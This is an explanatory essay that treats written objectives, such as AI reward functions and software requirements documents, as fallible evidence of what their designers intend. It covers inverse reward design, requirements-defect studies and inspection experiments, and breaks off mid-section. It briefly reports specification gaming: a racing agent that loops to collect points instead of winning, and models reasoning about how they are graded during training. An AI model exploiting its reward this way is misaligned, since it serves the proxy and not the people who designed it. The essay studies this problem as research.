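# Written objectives as fallible evidence of what designers want

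## Reward functions, requirements documents and what both leave out

A written objective is any explicit statement of what an agent should achieve. In artificial intelligence, it is often a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. Engineers train or program the agent to maximize the total. The nearest equivalent in software engineering is the requirements document, which states what a system must do and under which conditions. Researchers in reward design and requirements seldom cite each other, though they study much the same problem, which is that a system can fully satisfy a written objective without doing what its author wanted.

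*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses an example that Amodei and Clark described in 2016. An agent steering a boat in a racing game earned points, and it found that it could collect them by looping in place, so it did that instead of winning the race.

The points in that story can be read as a definition of what the agent should pursue or as evidence of what the designers wanted. If they are a definition, the boat did its job, and anyone who dislikes the result should have written a different one. Read as evidence, they make the loop look like a misreading, because the designers were presumably thinking of boats that go round the course, for which more points would have meant better racing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue for the second reading. They treat a reward function as an observation about the designer's intention, which an agent should interpret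 in light of the situations the designer wrote it for. They compare this to how people ordinarily understand speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said "all".

An agent that takes its written objective as a definitive statement of what its designer wants has no grounds for doubting it. If the agent instead treats the objective as fallible evidence, it can be unsure what the designer meant, and can act cautiously or ask for help where the uncertainty is large.

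### What an agent maximises

In the standard model, an agent chooses actions and an environment responds to them. Formally, the model is a Markov decision process with five parts: a set of environment states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward function, and a horizon, which is the number of steps the agent has. A policy assigns a probability to each available action in every state and at every time step. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of rewards. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the model defines optimal behaviour once a reward function is given, but does not include where that function came from.

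Many papers use a simple form of reward. The designer picks features, which are measurable properties of a course of action, and gives each one a weight. The reward for a course of action ξ is then the weighted sum

r(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ),

where each φ is the amount of one feature and each w is its weight.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that must reach a target across dirt and grass, preferring dirt. In a version with invented numbers, reaching the target adds 10 to the reward, each step subtracts 1, and each step on grass subtracts 1 more. The designer never considers lava, so it gets a weight of 0 instead of the −100 the designer would have given it. At a new site, the robot can go straight to the target across two cells of lava or take a longer route on dirt.

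| Route | Steps | Lava cells | Score with the written weights | Score with the intended weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 7 | 2 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 10 − 7 − 200 = −197 |
| Way round | 9 | 0 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 − 9 = 1 |

The robot drives into the lava because the written weights score that route two points higher. The proxy reward is the function the designer wrote. The intended reward, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the true reward, is the function that would express what the designer wants. The two give every route the same score on any site without lava, so testing on such sites could not have revealed the difference.

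A designer who finds a feature irrelevant writes a zero for it in the reward function, and a designer who never considered the feature in effect does the same, so the reward function looks identical in both cases. Sometimes the feature doesn't even have a zero. In the paper's fuller version of the story, the designer has trained a classifier to recognise the expected kinds of terrain. These don't include lava, so the classifier returns a meaningless label when given lava.

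The intended reward is an idealisation, because nobody has written it down and a person's wishes may not fit into a function at all. A proxy that differs from the intended reward is not necessarily a mistake, since what matters is the behaviour it produces. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Singh and colleagues showed in 2010 that the best reward to give an agent with limited abilities may differ from the measure the designer will use to judge it.

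### What a specification takes for granted

Requirements engineers work out what a system is for, write it down and check what they have written. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives a typical requirement for a lift: if someone inside pushes the door-open button while the car is standing at a floor, the doors must start opening within half a second.

Engineers can compare the finished system with the requirements document, which is called verification, or compare the document with the need it is meant to meet, which is called validation. The two are easily confused, but the looping boat would pass verification and fail validation. According to the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, engineers put most of their effort into verification because plenty of testing tools exist for it, although wrong assumptions about the world seem to be the more pressing problem in almost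 every discussion of safety.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the second check a precise form in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). They begin by separating the machine, which is the computer that engineers will program, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will notice the machine's effects. Zave sums up the paper's view of the environment in requirements work as "it is the only thing". A client who orders a lift controller cares about where the lift car goes, not about the bits in the controller's memory.

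The scheme has three kinds of statement:

- Requirements, R, are conditions in the environment that the client wishes to be true.
- Domain assumptions, D, are conditions in the environment that hold whatever the machine does.
- The specification, S, describes how the machine should behave, using only events and states that the machine and the environment share, such as sensor readings and motor commands.

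The document is adequate when the requirements follow from the domain assumptions and the specification together (D, S ⊢ R), without further knowledge of the environment.

Jackson's lift controller is an example of such an argument. The controller has to stop a rising car at a floor, but it cannot observe the car's position. It has a motor switch and a sensor that comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. One domain assumption is that the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification can therefore be to cut the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, so that the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. Without the 8-inch assumption, we could not infer from the specification where the car halts.

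The fatal accident of Lufthansa flight 2904 shows how a written condition can fail to capture what designers want. The Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 in heavy rain and a strong tailwind. Thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft, are extremely dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's logic was designed to block them until it was on the ground. A computer cannot detect directly whether an aircraft is on the ground, so the designers used a substitute. The reversers would deploy only if each of the two main landing legs bore at least 6,300 kg, enough to compress its shock absorber, according to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). The spoilers, wing panels that also help slow the aircraft, would deploy under the same condition or if wheel speeds exceeded 72 knots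 on both legs.

The pilots banked to counter a crosswind and touched down on the right leg, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The recorders registered the left leg's touchdown nine seconds and 755 metres later. In between, the crew set the reversers to full, but this had no effect and they could not override the block. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

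In Zave and Jackson's terms, the system met its specification, but the design relied on a false domain assumption, that an aircraft which has landed will promptly have its weight on both landing-gear legs. *Machine Learning in Production* uses the accident to make this point, though it is imprecise about two details. It describes wheel speed as a second way to release the reversers, but according to the official report, wheel speed could release only the spoilers. It also gives the requirement as keeping the reversers off in the air, which was met throughout at Warsaw. The requirement that failed was an unstated one, that the reversers should work once the aircraft is on the ground. The commission, however, named the crew's decisions as the cause, chiefly because they continued a landing they could still have abandoned, and treated the design as something that made matters worse.

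Berry (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that although the formula looks like logic, D and R are claims about the real world, so only observation can establish whether it holds.

### The parallel, and who drew it

With the scheme in hand, the two fields line up fairly well.

| Requirements engineering | Reward design |
| --- | --- |
| The client, who has a need | The designer, who has an intention |
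| Requirements | Intended reward |
| Specification | Proxy reward |
| Domain assumptions | The environments the designer had in mind |
| The developer, who builds to the specification | The agent, which maximises the proxy |

The lava robot is then a case like Warsaw, with the domain assumption that the ground is all dirt or grass. While that assumption holds, a robot that maximises the proxy also does what its designer wants. Once the assumption fails, this is no longer guaranteed, even though the reward function hasn't changed. This translation is inferred from the two sets of papers and appears in neither.

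As far as Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) knew, their paper *Superintelligence Safety* was the first to draw the general parallel. They consider a machine far more capable than people. Their examples are King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the world into paperclips because someone asked it for paperclips. They regard both as imprecise requirements and ask what their own field can offer. They think a formal notation would remove much of the ambiguity, but someone would still have to tie the symbols to things in the world, such as by defining exactly what a paperclip is, and that leaves loopholes. They know of no general solution for incompleteness, and they tentatively conclude that perfect specification may be impossible.

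In 2008, Jureta and colleagues loosened Zave and Jackson's formula by replacing strict entailment with a weaker relation that new information can overturn. They also added preferences, so that some requirements became optional. These changes bring the formula closer to a weighted reward, in which one good can be traded against another, but its goals are still those of the people who want the system. Kaindl and Ferdigg call for a version that also covers the system's own goals, including those it forms while running, and requires them to stay aligned with what people want. They pose this as a challenge and do not solve it. Their short position paper has no experiments and cites none of the work on reward design. The parallel also doesn't depend on a superintelligence, since the boat example already fits it.

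Berry asks what could count as a specification for an AI when nobody can state the task exactly, as with finding stop signs in photographs. Berry's answer is that it would include the measures people will use to evaluate the system, the values of those measures they will accept, and enough about the context of use to justify those values. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign, and a system returns 400 images, 190 of which contain one. It has found 95% of the images with signs, but more than half of what it returned is wrong. That may be good enough for collecting training pictures, because people can weed out the errors and have only 400 images to go through. In a self-driving car, the same system would brake for signs that are not there, and drivers behind could run into it. Since the same scores can be acceptable in one use and unacceptable in another, a number alone does not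 settle what its author would accept. This supports reading a written objective as evidence.

### Where the parallel breaks

The last row of the table is the weakest. A developer already knows a great deal that no document contains. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, describes requirements validation as highly dependent on such knowledge. A developer who received the lava robot's objective as a document, and then saw the site, would not need a clause about lava. She would make the robot avoid it, or ask the client whether the omission was deliberate. Clients can also object once they see the result. *Machine Learning in Production* describes customers who give a vague account of what they need and then complain, "no, not like that".

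An optimiser does none of this and only compares 3 with 1. A developer fills a gap in the text by guessing what is sensible, but an optimiser fills it with whatever scores best. A search for the highest score will tend to find cases where the agent scores higher than it should, and a harder search finds more of them. So an omission that is harmless in a requirements document may be serious in a reward function. This follows from what maximising means, but no experiment described above tests it directly.

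Requirements documents and reward functions also differ in form. The requirement "Never cross lava" applies however large the benefit of crossing, while a weight of −100 is a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. If a prize worth 300 lay on the far side of two lava cells, the robot would cross them even with the intended weights in the example.

Developers are not always reliable interpreters, though, since they have incentives of their own. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, compares specification in machine learning to what economists call principal–agent problems, where one person delegates a task to another whose understanding or incentives may differ. The contrast between a knowledgeable developer and an ignorant optimiser also doesn't fit every AI system. Language models have plenty of background knowledge, and reward-based training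 can lead them to apply some of it to the scoring. OpenAI found that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their environment was rewarded and graded during some such training.

Even a developer's helpful guesses cause problems. *Machine Learning in Production* lists them among the reasons why requirements are hard to get right, and gives the example of a watch that calls for help when its wearer falls. Engineers may trust their own sense of how long the watch should wait for the wearer to respond before it calls, when they should consult experts or run a study. A bad guess harms users, and even a good one leaves a gap in the document that nobody has a reason to notice until a system that cannot guess has to work from the same text.

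## What is wrong with requirements documents

Evidence of what requirements documents usually get wrong comes from problems that somebody noticed and wrote down. Researchers have classified such problems from a car-parts project at Bosch, a missile defence programme and a number of spacecraft.

A defect is a flaw in the document. An error is the mistake in someone's thinking that produced it, and a failure is what goes wrong in the running system as a result. For example, an engineer might misremember a voltage (the error) and type the wrong figure (the defect), which causes a component to burn out (the failure).

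Four kinds of defect affect what a reader learns from a requirements document. An omission is something the designer needs that the document leaves out. An incorrect statement is wrong about what the designer needs or about the world. A statement is ambiguous if a reasonable reader could interpret it in more than one way, and two statements are inconsistent if no system could satisfy both.

### The Bosch count

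In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski studied the development of a voltage converter for hybrid cars at Bosch. About 50 people worked on the project, and at least 30 of them depended directly on its system requirements, which numbered around 2,000 by the end. After each development step, engineers reviewed the requirements with a system tester present. Over four and a half years the team reported 588 defects in the requirements, 509 during these reviews and 79 later, mostly in design reviews and testing. Langenfeld and colleagues sorted the reports using IEEE 830, a standard that lists the qualities a requirements document should have, so each class of defect is the lack of one of those qualities.

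| Class | Found in review | Found later | Total | Share that escaped review | Average hours to repair if found later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect | 175 | 30 | 205 | 15% | 12 |
| Incomplete (omissions) | 135 | 19 | 154 | 12% | 17 |
| Not modifiable | 72 | 3 | 75 | 4% | 6 |
| Ambiguous | 41 | 7 | 48 | 15% | 11 |
| Not traceable | 35 | 10 | 45 | 22% | 4 |
| Inconsistent | 22 | 9 | 31 | 29% | 29 |
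| Not verifiable | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0% | – |
| Not ranked | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 |
| All | 509 | 79 | 588 | 13% | – |

Incorrect statements and omissions make up 61% of the total. Three of the smaller classes are mostly about upkeep. A requirement is not traceable if nobody can link it to its source, not modifiable if it is hard to change safely, and not ranked if it has no priority. A requirement is not verifiable if no test could show whether the system meets it.

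Many of the incorrect statements were slips. One requirement limited a voltage overshoot to a fixed allowance instead of the target voltage plus the allowance. All seven calculation defects that got past the reviews were wrong signs or wrong comparisons, such as "less than" for "greater than". In seven other cases, somebody entered a plausible parameter value so that a test could run before the hardware details were available, and nobody replaced it with the real one.

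The omissions were often forgotten special cases. For example, the converter came in several versions, and a requirement about the cooling fan lacked the note that it applied only to versions with a fan. Langenfeld and colleagues counted 34 such omissions, all of which were caught in reviews. In another 18, the requirement named a parameter but gave no value for it.

One ambiguous requirement used the word "average" without specifying which samples to average. Two engineers could compute different numbers from it, and neither number would look obviously wrong.

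Inconsistencies were rare but slow to repair. In the worst case, 16 requirements in different documents set interacting conditions on error signals. Nobody saw the conflict until system testing, and the repair took 86 hours. An average based on nine cases is shaky, but the other eight still average about 22 hours each, more than any other class. On the table's figures, inconsistencies were one in nine of the late defects and took up about a quarter of the late repair time. It makes sense that reviewers missed them more often, because a wrong sign is visible in a single requirement, but noticing a conflict requires having both sides of it in mind.

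The escape rates should be treated with some caution. To test how stable their classes were, Langenfeld and colleagues compared classifications of 16 randomly chosen reports, and 75% matched. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.57, which they call moderately stable. With only 16 reports, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Also, one person classified the review reports and another classified the later ones, so part of any difference between the two groups may come from the classifiers' different habits. If the second classifier had put three of the nine late inconsistencies under "incorrect", the escape rate for inconsistency would drop from 29% to 21%, which would still be the highest of the four main classes.

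People who classify requirements defects disagree because the same defect can make a requirement both incomplete and incorrect. The cooling fan requirement is incomplete because it lacks a clause, and incorrect because, without that clause, it makes a false claim about the versions that have no fan. In the Warsaw accident, the specification for the landing logic was incorrect because it relied on a false domain assumption about weight on the wheels. A textbook chapter, O'Reilly's *12.2 Safety requirements*, also rightly describes it as incomplete because it had not taken a rare situation into account.

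The counts also reflect how this team worked, and a team that worked differently could well get different ones. Langenfeld and colleagues attribute the small number of inconsistencies to the product being new and the same engineers writing its requirements throughout, so there were few old requirements for new ones to contradict. They credit having a tester at every review with keeping unverifiable requirements out of the later phases.

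### A missile system and a student project

In 1976 it was still an open question whether requirements had problems worth studying. Bell and Thayer's *Software Requirements* describes an already shrinking school of thought which held that requirements arise naturally and are correct by definition. People who treat a reward function as the definition of what its designer wants have the same attitude. Bell and Thayer, who worked for the defence contractor TRW, tested the school's view on two very different projects.

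In a graduate class at the University of California, Los Angeles, Barry Boehm gave one team a one-paragraph memo asking for a system to match students with jobs. The team turned it into 48 pages of requirements, which senior TRW staff thought better than most professional documents. A second team then had to design the system from those pages, and filed 20 reports describing 32 problems. Boehm, who sat in on the meetings between the teams, estimated that there were actually more than 50, or over one a page.

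The large project was a ballistic missile defence system with a million machine instructions and a 2,500-page specification. Two major reviews, in 1973 and 1975, produced 722 reports describing 972 distinct problems.

"Incorrect" was the most frequent class in the student project and in both reviews of the missile system, at over 30% each time. Inconsistency stayed between 9% and 10%, and Bell and Thayer could not explain why it was so steady. But the mix of problems depends on when in a project someone reviews the requirements. Unclear requirements fell from 25.4% of problems in the first missile review to 9.3% in the second, and the share of missing or inadequate requirements also fell. Within the incorrect class, reviewers at first objected mainly to what the software was supposed to do, and later to how well it was supposed to do it.

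At Bosch, incorrect statements were 35% of the total. That is close to Bell and Thayer's figure from four decades earlier in another industry, but some of the agreement may be luck, because the two studies define "incorrect" differently. Bell and Thayer also counted requirements as incorrect if they were untestable, repeated another requirement, or were so detailed that they left the designers no freedom. The Bosch study puts untestable requirements in a separate class. *Building a Requirement Fault Taxonomy*, from a NASA project, makes redundancy a separate class and splits ambiguity into poor translation and lack of clarity. The counts do support the claim that incorrect statements and omissions are both common wherever people look for them, but the exact percentages do not transfer from one project to another.

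In the student project, the classification of problems also depended on who did it. Bell and Thayer found three inconsistencies among the 32 problems, while the students, who classified their own reports, found none. The students apparently reasoned that if two requirements conflict, the document as a whole is ambiguous on that point.

Researchers can reduce this kind of noise with extra work. Basili and Weiss (1983), in *A Methodology For Collecting Valid Software Engineering Data*, had programmers fill in a form whenever they changed the software, and interviewed them about the forms during development. They concluded that without such checks, as much as half of the data might be wrong. They criticise Endres's earlier study of an IBM operating system because he classified the errors after development had ended and without talking to the programmers. Endres had traced nearly half of the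 errors to misunderstandings of the problem or of its possible solutions. Bell and Thayer also worked mainly from the text of old reports. The Bosch team did somewhat better, since an engineer who had been on the project from the start was available to settle hard cases.

### What testers and operators find

Most of the defects that reviewers catch no longer matter. Spacecraft projects provide evidence of the defects that reviewers miss, because their engineers record problems during testing and for years after launch.

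In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined errors that engineers found during the integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Lutz traced each one from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, then to the flaw in the development process that made the error likely.

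In about half of the safety-related cases (52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. In others, an operation was missing, often a check that incoming data made sense. The main human error behind both kinds was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors with this cause involved a missing requirement. Errors that did not threaten safety came more often from the design phase. *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, a later paper by Lutz and Mikulski, restates the main finding that the most common causes were misunderstandings about how the software connects with the rest of the system and discrepancies between the documented and actual requirements.

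Omissions are even more prominent in problems that arose after launch. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examined the 189 most serious anomaly reports from seven spacecraft in flight. Operators file a report whenever a spacecraft does something they did not expect. Engineers responded to 44 of the reports by changing the flight software. Eleven of these changes implemented a new requirement, and none corrected an existing one.

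Seven of the eleven new requirements dealt with rare events, and the other four compensated for hardware problems. On one spacecraft, drifting debris temporarily blinded the instruments that determined its position, so engineers added a requirement that the software handle this if it happened again. Another requirement was added after a damaged solar panel would not deploy. Lutz and Mikulski take the absence of corrections as a sign that testing removes incorrect requirements fairly well. They are less hopeful about the omissions because they find it hard to see how the original requirements work could have prevented them.

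Eleven cases are not many, and it is debatable whether some are defects, since a document is not obviously at fault for failing to provide for a part that breaks years later. Still, similar gaps turned up before launch. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) includes data from 463 reports from testing the two Mars Exploration Rovers. Engineers changed the flight software in response to 218 of them, and 46 of those changes, about a fifth, supplied a requirement that was missing or incomplete, compared with a quarter in flight. Many of these requirements concerned timing or start-up, such as having a component wait until a motor had finished its first movement.

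The longest historical record is Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a NASA review of 55 software incidents between 1962 and 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. Prokop judged that adding code could have averted 22 of the incidents (40%). One was the loss of Mars Polar Lander in 1999, whose software misinterpreted a signal as a landing and shut the engine down too early. Only 16% of the incidents were programming mistakes in the traditional sense.

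Prokop warns against reading the 40% as the share caused by missing requirements, because with hindsight it is easy to think of code that would have helped, and requirements in practice are much less detailed than that. When F-22 fighters ran into trouble at the international date line in 2007, for example, a requirement that the software allow for crossing it might have helped, but a realistic test flight might have been a better way to find the problem. Prokop also judged that in 16% of the incidents, nobody could have known about the danger with reasonable effort. Even if all of these are among the 22 with missing code, that leaves 13 incidents, about a quarter of the total, where somebody could reasonably have seen the need for the code. This figure is rough because it rests on subjective judgements about incidents famous enough to have left good documentation.

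Lutz and Mikulski report that Lauesen and Vinter examined 200 of the 800 defect reports that had accumulated a few months after a product's release. About half involved requirements, and the most common problem was a requirement nobody had written down. According to Langenfeld and colleagues, around 60% of Lauesen and Vinter's requirements defects were unstated demands, while 26% of those at Bosch were omissions.

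Together, these studies suggest that people who read a document mostly find wrong statements, while people who run the system mostly find omissions. The Bosch data do not fit this pattern neatly, since omissions were 27% of the defects found in review and 24% of those found later. However, the converter was still six months from production when the study ended, so the later defects came from development and testing, not ordinary use. The comparison across studies is also loose, because a spacecraft, a car part and a commercial product differ in much more than when their defects were found.

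### Which defects do harm

A defect does not always lead to a failure, and whether it does depends a good deal on the reader. At Bosch, 85 of the 588 defects were in the wording of a requirement, and none of these surfaced after the reviews.

Langenfeld and colleagues regard most of these wording defects as cosmetic, because engineers understood the intended meaning even when the literal meaning was different. One requirement was written as if the control unit had to reach a certain voltage, but everybody on the project knew that it meant the output. They make an exception for ambiguous words like "average", because a reader can pick the wrong meaning and have no reason to suspect it.

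Loose wording did little harm at Bosch because the readers knew the subject, but it can do harm where such readers are missing or don't think to ask. On one spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument cover and "stow" meant opening it, and Lutz and Mikulski report that this caused a defect in flight. In the rover tests, they found 31 reports in which the software had behaved correctly and the tester had misunderstood what it was supposed to do. One tester expected a unit that was switched off to reject commands, but the unit carried them out when it restarted. The requirement was sound, but an operator with the same misunderstanding could still have caused serious trouble.

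Good sense helps a reader less with omissions, because every sentence in the document may be true and clear and give a careful reader nothing to query. Bell and Thayer give an example from real-time software. A requirement sets the response time for normal inputs, and the designers meet it. Unusual inputs then turn out to be frequent, and they slow the system so much that its average performance is unacceptable. In a missile defence system, this could make the mission fail. Bell and Thayer say that nobody can expect the designers of individual modules to think of such cases unless the requirements mention them.

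Wrong numbers can also be dangerous, and more so when more depends on them. Lutz found that 73% of faults involving an erroneous value in a condition or limit were safety-related. In the Warsaw case, the engineers had written such a limit for the weight that each landing leg had to bear.

This suggests that how often a defect occurs in human projects is a poor guide to how much harm it would do in an AI's reward function. An optimiser that takes the text literally would lack the background knowledge that made most of the wording defects at Bosch harmless. This is an extrapolation, since none of the studies involved an AI system reading a document.

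### Where defects come from

The mistakes that cause defects are harder to study than the defects themselves, because by the time someone finds a defect, its author may have left or forgotten how it happened. Bell and Thayer note that their reports seldom included a reason for the defect, and that it was usually too late to reconstruct one.

Walia and Carver attempted a general classification based on a review of published studies. It separates the mistakes of individual people from weaknesses in the process they followed and from mistakes in documenting what they had understood. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Training may help an engineer who doesn't know the subject, but it will do little for one who wasn't told about a change. Langenfeld and colleagues tried the scheme on the Bosch reports but had to abandon it because the results depended on who did the classifying.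 Agreement was only moderate on what was wrong with a sentence, and evidently worse on what its author had been thinking.

Some causes are visible without such a scheme. At Bosch, many wording defects came from engineers copying old requirements that already had them. Parameters had provisional values because someone had reasonably planned to fill them in later. The design of the database contributed to the missing notes about versions, because engineers normally defined a version by setting its parameters, and a requirement that applied to only one version was an exception.

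In the spacecraft studies, the recurring cause of faults was that one group lacked information another group had. Lutz found that safety-related faults at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, rather than within them. The developers had incomplete information about the hardware and mistaken assumptions about the conditions in which their programs would run. NASA (2013) describes a similar exercise in which a spacecraft team traced most of 130 root causes to an inadequate understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, and few to coding errors.

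In Zave and Jackson's terms, the domain assumptions were wrong or nobody had written them down. Lutz cites Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, who lists beliefs that are often false in control systems: that the specification is correct, that engineers can realistically predict where the software will run, and that they can anticipate every circumstance in which it will have to act. Someone who holds the last belief has no reason to look for omissions.

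Investigators partly choose how far back to trace a cause. In an article on spacecraft accidents, Leveson argues that systemic factors, such as poor reporting of problems or an ineffective safety programme, lie behind the specific technical cause, and that accidents which look different are strikingly similar at this level. Someone who classifies a cause as "missing requirement" and stops there is correct, but may not have found out why the requirement was missing.

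### Defects that nobody reported

All of these figures count only defects that somebody noticed and thought worth recording. Bell and Thayer observe that a problem report takes little effort to fill in, but whoever files one has to put a criticism in writing and be willing to defend it, so people don't bother with small problems. The student project recorded 32 problems, while Boehm estimated more than 50, and his notes suggest that his estimate was low. Projects that keep good records also tend to be the careful ones. In a typical project of the time, programmers decided on requirements as they went along and told each other informally, so there were no records for researchers to study.

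The bias probably affects omissions most. A reviewer who finds a wrong sign can point to it, and two people who read a sentence differently will eventually discover that they disagree. But nothing in the document shows that a requirement is missing, so the omission is discovered only if somebody independently thinks of the situation it should have covered, or if that situation occurs.

Bell and Thayer left "incomplete" off the students' form because they feared it would attract every request for more detail, though the form still offered "more information needed" and "other". When they read the 48 pages themselves, they found lists of functions introduced by "such as" or "including but not limited to", and lists of data that ended in "etc." A client could later have used those phrases to demand almost anything. Bell and Thayer suspect that the design team didn't report the phrases because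 it never reached detailed design, when someone would have had to decide what "etc." covered.

The share of omissions in a published count is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although nobody can calculate by how much from the reports alone. The zero weight for lava in the earlier example would not appear in these counts until a robot encountered lava. Anyone who uses the counts to model designers' mistakes has the same problem.

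## How people find defects in requirements

Software teams usually look for defects in a requirements document by having several people read it. In an inspection, each reviewer first reads the document alone and writes down every suspected defect. The reviewers then meet to pool their lists, and the author fixes the defects.

Researchers compare ways of reading by their detection rate, the number of defects that reviewers find divided by the number known to be in the document. To get the number of known defects, researchers either plant defects or search the document themselves and list what they find. Like the counts of reported defects, this number leaves out any that nobody has thought of, so the true detection rates are probably lower.

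### Ways of reading

The simplest method is ad hoc reading, in which reviewers rely on their own experience to look for anything wrong. Many companies give reviewers a checklist instead, built from the lessons of earlier inspections. A typical item is to check whether the document clearly defines all interfaces. Everyone on the team normally works through the same list. Reviewers learn from it what to worry about, but not how to find out whether an interface is clearly defined.

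In inspection research, a scenario is a procedure for finding one class of defect. Each reviewer on a team gets a different scenario, so one might check that the document specifies every data object consistently while another looks for missing functions. This is meant to help the team cover more of the document, since reviewers with the same general instructions will tend to notice and overlook the same defects.

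Perspective-based reading divides the work according to who will later depend on the document. Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, describe versions for a tester, a designer and a user. Each reviewer has to produce something: the designer sketches a high-level design, the user drafts a manual, and the tester makes up tests for every requirement. While doing this, the tester asks:

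- Do I have enough information to decide what to test and what counts as a pass?
- Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
- Will the test give the correct value in the correct units?
- Could the developer interpret the requirement differently, and would that affect my test?
- Does the requirement make sense, given what I know about the application?

Together, these questions cover all four main kinds of defect, and writing the test makes them hard to skip. For example, someone who only reads the Bosch requirement about an "average" may not notice that it doesn't say which samples to use, but a tester needs to know this to calculate the expected result.

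### Experiments with guided reading

Porter, Votta and Basili (1998) compared ad hoc reading, checklists and scenarios in their 1995 report, *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*. Their readers were 48 graduate students in computer science. In a second paper with the same title, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies.

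The readers worked in teams of three. Each team inspected a 24-page specification for a system that monitors water levels and a 31-page specification for a car's cruise control. The experimenters had found 42 defects in the first document and 26 in the second, none of them planted. Readers had two hours for each document, followed by a meeting. The table gives the average share of the known defects that a team reported.

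| Document | Readers | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water level | Students | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Water level | Professionals | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Cruise control | Students | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Cruise control | Professionals | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenarios did best in every row. Checklists, which Porter and Votta call the industry standard, did no better than letting people read however they chose, and the professionals did significantly worse with them. The scenarios did best even though Porter and Votta estimated afterwards that the scenarios addressed only about half of the defects on the checklist. According to Basili and colleagues, the student experiment showed that a scenario helped readers find the defects it was aimed at and made them no worse at finding others.

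Surprisingly, the professionals found fewer defects than the students with every method, possibly because the documents were mostly in a formal tabular notation and the students were taking a course in formal methods. The figures for professionals are also rough, since each is an average of two teams. Teams that used scenarios on the first document had to use them again on the second, because they could hardly forget what they had learned. Porter and Votta acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell whether the teams that used only scenarios were better to begin with.

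Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, ran the experiment independently with the original materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped. They offer several hypotheses for this result and describe difficulties in using the materials in a setting with different skills and a different culture. A scenario is a set of instructions, so its benefit plausibly depends on how well one person writes it and how well another follows it. Because the replication failed, we should not treat the gain of about 16 points in the first two experiments as a property of scenarios in general.

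The replication did agree with the original that meetings produced no net gain. Porter and Votta found that professional teams discovered 5.0% of the known defects at the meeting, but failed to report 6.7% that a member had already found. For students, the gain was 3.9% and the loss 7.2%. Perhaps colleagues talked the reviewer out of reporting a defect, or the reviewer could no longer reconstruct what had seemed wrong.

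Basili and colleagues tested perspective-based reading on software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 in a pilot and 14 in a second run in 1995. On the first day, the developers used their usual technique, which relied on a list of issues that had needed clarification in the past. Two days later, they each learned one perspective and applied it to different documents. Two of the documents were generic, about a cash machine and a parking garage, and two came from NASA's work on flight dynamics. All contained planted defects.

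In the 1995 run, individual readers found 32% of the defects in the generic documents with the new technique, compared with 25% before. On the NASA documents the rates were 51% and 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pilot found no significant difference for individuals on either kind of document.

Basili and colleagues were more interested in teams, but they had too few people to form many, so they simulated them. They combined the lists of three individuals, one for each perspective, and counted every defect that at least one of them found. For the generic documents in 1995, the average simulated team found 62% of the defects with perspectives and 48% without. For the NASA documents, the figures were 85% and 79%. Both differences were statistically significant.

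A rough calculation suggests that only a small part of the gain from perspectives comes from different readers finding different defects, which is the main argument for using them. If three people each find 32% of the defects independently, together they will find 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%. If each finds 25%, they will find about 58%. So we would expect better individual reading alone to produce a gap of about 11 points between the teams, and the actual gap was 14. On the NASA documents the perspectives overlapped much more, and several developers admitted they were tempted to return to their old habits.

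Everyone used the usual technique first, so practice may also explain some of the improvement. Experience in the role did not help noticeably. Less experienced readers seemed to follow the instructions more closely, while one of the more experienced readers commented, "I reverted to what I normally do."

### Why omissions need a list

*An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2020) studies a situation in which many readers lack the relevant expertise. Novice reviewers looked for security defects in short descriptions of web applications. The descriptions contained 14 planted defects: four omissions, four ambiguities, four inconsistencies and two incorrect statements.

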